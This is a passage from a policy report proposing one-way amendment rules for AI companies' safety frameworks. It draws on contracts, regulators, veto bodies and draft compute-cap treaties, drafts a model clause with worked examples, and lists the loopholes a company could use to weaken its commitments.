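A contract makes loosening expensive without forbidding it. In the earlier example, the company would relax a safeguard if the risk was 10 percent or less, although society's limit was 1 percent. If the company had promised a customer to keep the safeguard, and the damages for breaking that promise took nine tenths of its gain from relaxing it, the company's limit would also fall to 1 percent.

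The damages would have to be set at about the right level, since an amount larger than the whole gain from relaxing a commitment would also stop the relaxations that society wants. The customer can also release the company from the promise. A business that wants the less restricted model will probably do so for a small discount, so the company should make the promise to a party that would suffer from a safety failure, such as a government or an insurer.

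A regulator is harder to buy off. A law could require an agency to approve any looser framework before it takes effect, much as the FDA must approve a weaker drug warning, and the board could not repeal that law. The legislature could still relax its own statute, as happened with the Omnibus, but it would have to do so in public, by a recorded vote. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, while a board can act in an afternoon.

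The remaining candidate is a body inside or beside the company that holds a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is only consulted on amendments. To be effective, the veto must also cover changes to itself, as the clause about bicycles does, so that the board needs the body's consent to change the commitments, change the veto or replace the framework with a new document. The board must not be able to dismiss the body's members or cut its budget, because otherwise four directors could get around the veto by choosing who holds it. Somebody must be able to take the board to court if it breaks the rule anyway, or the body can only object in public.

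### The democratic objection in a private company

The New Zealand clause offended people because voters can normally reverse a policy by electing a different Parliament. If 60 percent of MPs must agree to reverse it, a party can lose an election and still keep its policy.

Most of this objection does not apply to a company. The public does not elect the directors, and the people a failed safeguard would harm have no vote on the board. Shareholders do have a vote, but Posner and Vermeule note that later shareholders buy voluntarily, at a price that reflects the company's existing commitments, whereas a legislature binds people not yet born. Shareholders who bought before the company adopted the rule have a stronger complaint, though many of them could sell.

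A one-way rule in a company's framework is less troubling because an elected legislature can override the framework. Posner and Vermeule make the same point about agencies that bind themselves, arguing that entrenchment is less troubling when Congress can undo it.

The objection is still partly right, because entrenchment stops a later board from acting on what it has learned, just as it would stop a later Parliament. If a few developers supply a technology that most people depend on, giving an unelected body a veto over their safeguards also raises a question of legitimacy, since that body would decide matters that voters care about, such as how much help a model may give with biology. The rule would then be better set in law than in company policy.

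The Law Society's distinction between electoral law and debated policy is useful here too. A company's case for entrenchment is strongest for clauses on how it makes decisions, such as whose consent it needs and what it must publish. It is weaker for a particular threshold or test, which the company may well have got wrong.

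## One-way rules for capability thresholds and required safeguards

No published proposal seems to set out a complete one-way rule for an AI developer's safety framework. Several draft treaties contain parts of one, because they limit the computation a developer may use to train a model and need a way to change that limit. A company that wanted a complete rule would have to assemble it from those drafts and from older rules, such as those for changing drug labels, water permits and the ozone treaty.

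### Draft treaties with adjustable limits

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it.

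The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a one-way rule. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto it. Suppose a new training method makes runs of 5 × 10²³ operations as dangerous as runs at the old limit, and the Director-General halves the limit on 1 March. If China or the United States objects, the old limit returns on 31 March. The limit is therefore easy to tighten for thirty days, but keeping it tighter after that is as hard as loosening it. Scher and colleagues expect the consensus requirement to make it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure. They also wanted a check on overzealous officials who might impose useless restrictions.

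A Director-General could also use the emergency power to loosen a limit, for example by claiming that member states urgently needed a higher one to train a model for cyber-defence. A company that copies this power should write "tighten" where the draft refers to changes.

A related draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Article XIV of the draft lets a majority of the council change technical definitions in either direction, but a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the main text.

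*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations. To lift the ban, the agency in charge would need "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft treaty does not require such evidence to raise the limit tenfold. Miotti expected the limit to fall over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation.

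A compute limit that nobody changes gets looser as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, so a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ to stay equally strict. A rule that cuts the limit every year unless the parties vote against it therefore suits compute limits better than a ban on raising them.

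The drafters also disagree about where to set the initial threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty and verification proposals. Four of them would ban training above a fixed limit, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

Ending an agreement loosens it more than any amendment could. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers several exit conditions, including a fixed time limit, an absence of AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI project. A time limit ends the restrictions whether or not anyone has shown that this is safe. An absence of incidents may only mean that the restrictions worked.

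Suggestions for companies' own frameworks have been more modest. After Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, people discussing the change online suggested a public comment period before such changes take effect and a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as it begins to apply. One participant replied that a late change can be honest, because a company may learn most about a risk shortly before the rule applies.

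### What loosens each part of a framework

A one-way rule has to cover more than thresholds, because a company can relax a commitment by changing any part of it.

| Part of the framework | Changes that loosen it | How measurable | Instrument that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A higher level of ability, an added condition, or one trigger fewer | Poorly, apart from any numbers | Outside consent |
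| Required safeguards | A lower standard, a deleted control, or fewer kinds of attacker covered | Filters fairly well, security poorly | Non-regression test with a fixed baseline |
| Evaluation methods | Tests that bring out less of a model's ability | Poorly | Old and new tests side by side |
| Evaluation frequency | Longer gaps between tests | Well | Strict limit on the gap |
| Scope | Fewer models, risks or uses covered | Lists well, definitions poorly | Outside consent |
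| Consequence of crossing | A pause becomes a delay, or a delay becomes a report | Fairly well | Outside consent, plus an escape clause written in advance |

Small edits can loosen a threshold. Anthropic crosses the automated-research threshold in its policy if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for up to five times what those staff cost, or if automating AI research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Deleting either trigger, or adding a condition to one, loosens the threshold. Cutting the factor from five to two also loosens it, though a smaller number may look stricter, because models that cost three times as much as the staff would no longer count.

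Safeguards are better measured against a fixed baseline than against last year's version. If each new filter may be 2 percent less effective than the one before it, ten replacements could reduce protection to about 82 percent of its original level. Measuring every replacement against the first filter prevents these losses from accumulating.

Changing a test can loosen a threshold even if the threshold's wording stays the same. Suppose safeguards are required when 20 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help. With the same model, 24 succeed on the old task but only 15 on a new, harder one, so the model falls below the threshold. If the company runs both tasks on several models, it can measure the difference and adjust the threshold. With these figures, a threshold of 12 on the new task would be at least as strict as 20 on the old one.

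Who runs the tests matters too. Zhu found that OpenAI replaced its early promise to continue enabling external research and government access with only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

OpenAI narrowed the scope of its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would use its terms of service to handle the risk of its models manipulating people, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring use after release. This may be sensible, but terms of service mainly bind users, whereas a safety framework binds the company.

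The same revision changed the consequences of reaching a risk threshold. OpenAI had said that it would not release a model above "medium" risk. It now said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Weakening the consequences makes every threshold less restrictive, so this part of a framework should have the strongest protection against loosening. An escape clause, with conditions that an outsider can check, should address the company's worry about being left behind.

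### Strict bars for numbers and outside consent for words

Numerical limits make it easy to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use numerical caps to avoid disputes over what words mean, and they cite the 1974 agreement that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They would rather limit AI models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

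Anthropic's policy includes some numbers that outsiders could hold it to. For example, it sets a minimum of 200 employees who receive unredacted Risk Reports. If Anthropic cut that minimum to 100, anyone could tell without an expert that the rule had been loosened. A drafter can also specify in advance what evidence would justify a lower number, and bar even the outside body from consenting to a cut without new evidence of that kind. This leaves the company less to lobby about.

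A strict bar needs a number that outsiders can measure. In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, to be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how the limits would be enforced. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even under a ban on loosening such a limit, OpenAI could change how it calculates the score.

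Most capability thresholds are defined by phrases such as "significantly help" or "basic technical backgrounds". Nobody can list in advance every kind of evidence that would justify new wording, and a ban on all changes would stop a company from even fixing an ambiguous sentence. Someone therefore has to judge the reasons for each proposed change, and that person should not gain from it.

The loss of a fixed number counts as a loosening, and Zhu found that it happened repeatedly when companies revised their thresholds and triggers.

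### A model clause

The following clause was written for this report, based on the precedents, and no developer has adopted it. It assumes a company with a safety officer, a board of directors and an outside body that holds a veto.

1. The safety officer may tighten any commitment by publishing the new wording, which takes effect at once. The board may do the same by simple majority.
2. The board must vote within 180 days on whether to keep a tightening that the officer made alone. If a simple majority supports it, it becomes permanent. Otherwise it expires. If the board holds no vote, the tightening stays in force until it does.
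3. For every revision, the company publishes a marked-up copy and a list of all changes, with the direction of each. An outside auditor checks the list within 14 days. Mixed and doubtful changes count as loosenings.
4. A loosening takes effect at least 60 days after the company publishes it. It does not apply to any model that the company had begun to train by the date of publication.
5. The company must show that the weaker commitment is safe enough, and must disclose every experiment it ran on the question. To loosen a number, it needs new evidence that would have justified the weaker number from the start. A change in its own guidelines does not count as evidence.
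6. A loosening needs a simple majority of the board and the written consent of the outside body, with published reasons. If the outside body does not answer, the existing commitment stands.
7. The outside body may exempt one named use from a safeguard for up to a year.
8. These rules apply to every public safety promise, whichever document contains it. They also apply to any new interpretation or test that makes a promise less demanding.
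9. To change this clause, replace the framework, dismiss a member of the outside body or cut its budget, the company must follow the procedure for loosening.

The drug-label rule inspired the fast route for tightening, the water-permit rule inspired the test for new evidence, and the ozone treaty inspired the one-year exemptions. The clause requires only a simple majority because requiring more votes adds little protection when directors share an interest.

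Under the treaty draft, an emergency tightening lapses if the council does not act. With such a rule, directors who disliked a safeguard could end it by leaving it off the agenda, so the clause requires them to vote. The required vote also limits the safety officer, who could otherwise halt a product for years by signature alone.

Point 4 removes much of the motive for a last-minute change, since relaxing the rule cannot help the model that is waiting for release. But a company that finds a genuine mistake in the rule late must still apply it to one more model, unless the outside body grants an exemption. The figures of 14, 60 and 180 days are guesses, and a company should expect to adjust them.

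Karnofsky's warning about rigid commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also applies to this clause. A company should therefore place only a few commitments under it at first, mainly those whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Who could hold the veto

A body that consents to loosening a commitment must know what is happening inside the company, gain nothing from the change, and be able to block it. No existing candidate meets all three conditions.

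| Candidate | Information | Independence | Power at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Separate trustees, whom founders and employees together can overrule | Consultation on amendments |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI Foundation) | Depends on what staff and leadership bring to it | A committee of the Foundation's board | Oversight of leadership's decisions |
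| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the best, from inside the company | Depend on the company for access | None over amendments |
| Auditors and outside reviewers | Whatever the company shows them | Good under strict conflict rules | Publishing their findings |
| Regulator | Framework texts, and more if the law requires it | Independent of the company, less so of the government | Whatever the law grants |

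With a small change in wording, Anthropic's policy could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's explicit approval for any loosening, as it already does for Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. The trustees would also need protection from being overruled, which the policy cannot provide.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management makes the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee only oversees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that staff must pass a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, and that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The committee could hold a veto, but it would need to see every proposed loosening. If the Foundation's wealth depends mainly on the value of OpenAI, its directors also have a financial reason to consent to it.

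Evaluators who work inside a company could see failed experiments and unfinished safeguards that are left out of board papers. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators all the access the companies promised in September 2026, and an evaluator who refuses consent may worry about losing the access they have. Evaluators are therefore better suited to checking evidence than to holding a veto.

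Anthropic sets fairly strict rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to anyone there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good. An auditor could classify changes under the model clause. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current text treats every unannounced change as the new baseline, so the auditor has to read the old versions too.

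If the law let a regulator refuse consent, it could do so without fear of losing a client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework because the evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment. Another framework it discusses allows for blocking or reversing deployments that fail. In Europe, the AI Office already receives each new version of its signatories' frameworks, so it could at least classify the changes under present law. But a government may consent too readily if it wants powerful models for national security, or refuse everything if it fears blame.

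The most practical arrangement for Anthropic would be for the trustees to hold the veto, an auditor to classify amendments, and the embedded evaluators to check the evidence. A company without a body like the Trust would have to create one or wait for a law.

### Raising an automated-research threshold

Suppose a company uses Anthropic's definition and proposes to replace a doubling of the pace of AI progress with a tripling. Anthropic's example assumes normal growth of 9-fold a year, so the threshold would rise from 81-fold growth in a year to 729-fold. If the company expects 200-fold growth next year, or about 2.4 years' normal progress, it would meet the old threshold but not the new one.

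On day 0 the company publishes the proposal and lists it as a loosening. The auditor agrees within 14 days, because every pace that meets the new threshold also meets the old one, but not the reverse. If the company had called the change a clarification, the auditor would have corrected the label.

Point 4 then runs into a problem, because this threshold concerns the pace of the whole company's research, not one model. The company and the outside body would have to agree that the old wording still governs all progress before day 60. A good drafter would write that rule into the threshold.

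To loosen a threshold set at a doubling of the pace, the company needs new evidence that this level was wrong from the start. It might show that the pace doubled for a year without accelerating further, and let the embedded evaluators check its figures. The expense of safeguards does not count as evidence, and neither does a rival's lack of such a threshold. If the company has not yet experienced a doubling, it probably has no suitable evidence, and the outside body must refuse the change.

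A mistaken refusal would be tolerable here because none of the measures that Anthropic's policy calls for at this threshold stops the company from working. If crossing the threshold required a pause, a mistaken refusal would do far more harm, and the company would need an escape clause.

The company could also add a threshold at 1.5 times the normal pace, with lighter safeguards. This is a tightening, so the company could do it on day 0 without consent, then gather the missing evidence while those safeguards are in force. Anthropic notes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible.

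### Swapping a listed security control for an outcome standard

Suppose the framework requires central control over the third-party applications and software updates on employees' computers, and the company wants to replace this requirement with a promise that opportunistic theft of model weights will be unlikely. Anthropic gives such controls as an example of a precaution against this kind of theft.

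The auditor would classify the swap as mixed, and therefore as a loosening. The company can split it into two steps. On day 0 the safety officer adds the outcome standard and keeps the control as a minimum. This is a tightening and takes effect immediately. The company then proposes to delete the control.

As evidence, it offers a new system in which employees' computers cannot reach the weights. Testers try 20 times to steal the weights with the control switched off, and they fail every time. But even if the true success rate were 14 percent, 20 failures in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time. With 100 failures in a row, the same would be true of a success rate of 3 percent. The outside body could ask for 80 more attempts, or allow one team to work without the control for a year and report what happens.

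If the tests go well, the board approves the deletion, the outside body consents, and the control ends on day 60 for models whose training starts after day 0, while older models keep it. The company gets the change it wanted after two months' delay and some testing, but must run two systems for a while.

### Ways round the clause

A company under pressure to release a model may try to loosen a commitment without starting the amendment procedure, most easily by reinterpreting the commitment's wording. At Anthropic, the public may never learn of a lenient reading by the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company could publish every ruling on whether it has reached a threshold, with reasons, and treat any ruling more lenient than an earlier one as a loosening. It would then have to justify the difference to an outsider.

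Weaker testing is harder to detect. A team can spend less time drawing out a model's abilities and report a low score, while leaving the threshold and the test's name unchanged. The best protection is to let embedded evaluators run some of the tests, with a minimum budget of staff time and computing power. The company should also keep running one older test unchanged as a reference, even after adopting better ones, and explain any sudden fall in scores.

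Companies also move commitments into other documents. Zhu counted eight such moves in revisions that came with some public account of the changes, and readers could not identify six of them from that account. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance framework and did not mention the move in its announcement. Three earlier versions of that framework are no longer on the portal that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check the framework's list of changes against them.

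OpenAI also has two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers matters such as models regulated by the EU's AI Act, and the company says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A commitment moved from one document to the other could cover fewer dangers even if its wording stayed the same. To prevent this, a company could give each commitment a permanent number in a public register and record where it now appears. The model clause would apply to the numbered commitment wherever it appeared, and the definitions that applied before the move would still apply after it.

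Replacing a framework with a new one under a new name raises the same problem for every commitment at once. Sometimes a company has good reasons to start again. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face attack. Under point 9, stricter parts of a replacement could still take effect immediately as additions to the old framework. The old commitments would lapse only after the company had matched each one to a successor or obtained consent to drop it.

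A company can also replace the file quietly. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text at the same web address or under the same version number, and in two of them the changes were material. The company could publish a hash of each version, a short code calculated from the file, so that changing even one character of the file would change the code. An archive outside the company's control would have to keep the old files. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones.

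None of these countermeasures would stop a company from abandoning its voluntary framework and ignoring the clause. California would still require a large developer to publish some framework, but the company could choose a thinner one. Only a contract or a law that protected the original commitments could prevent that.
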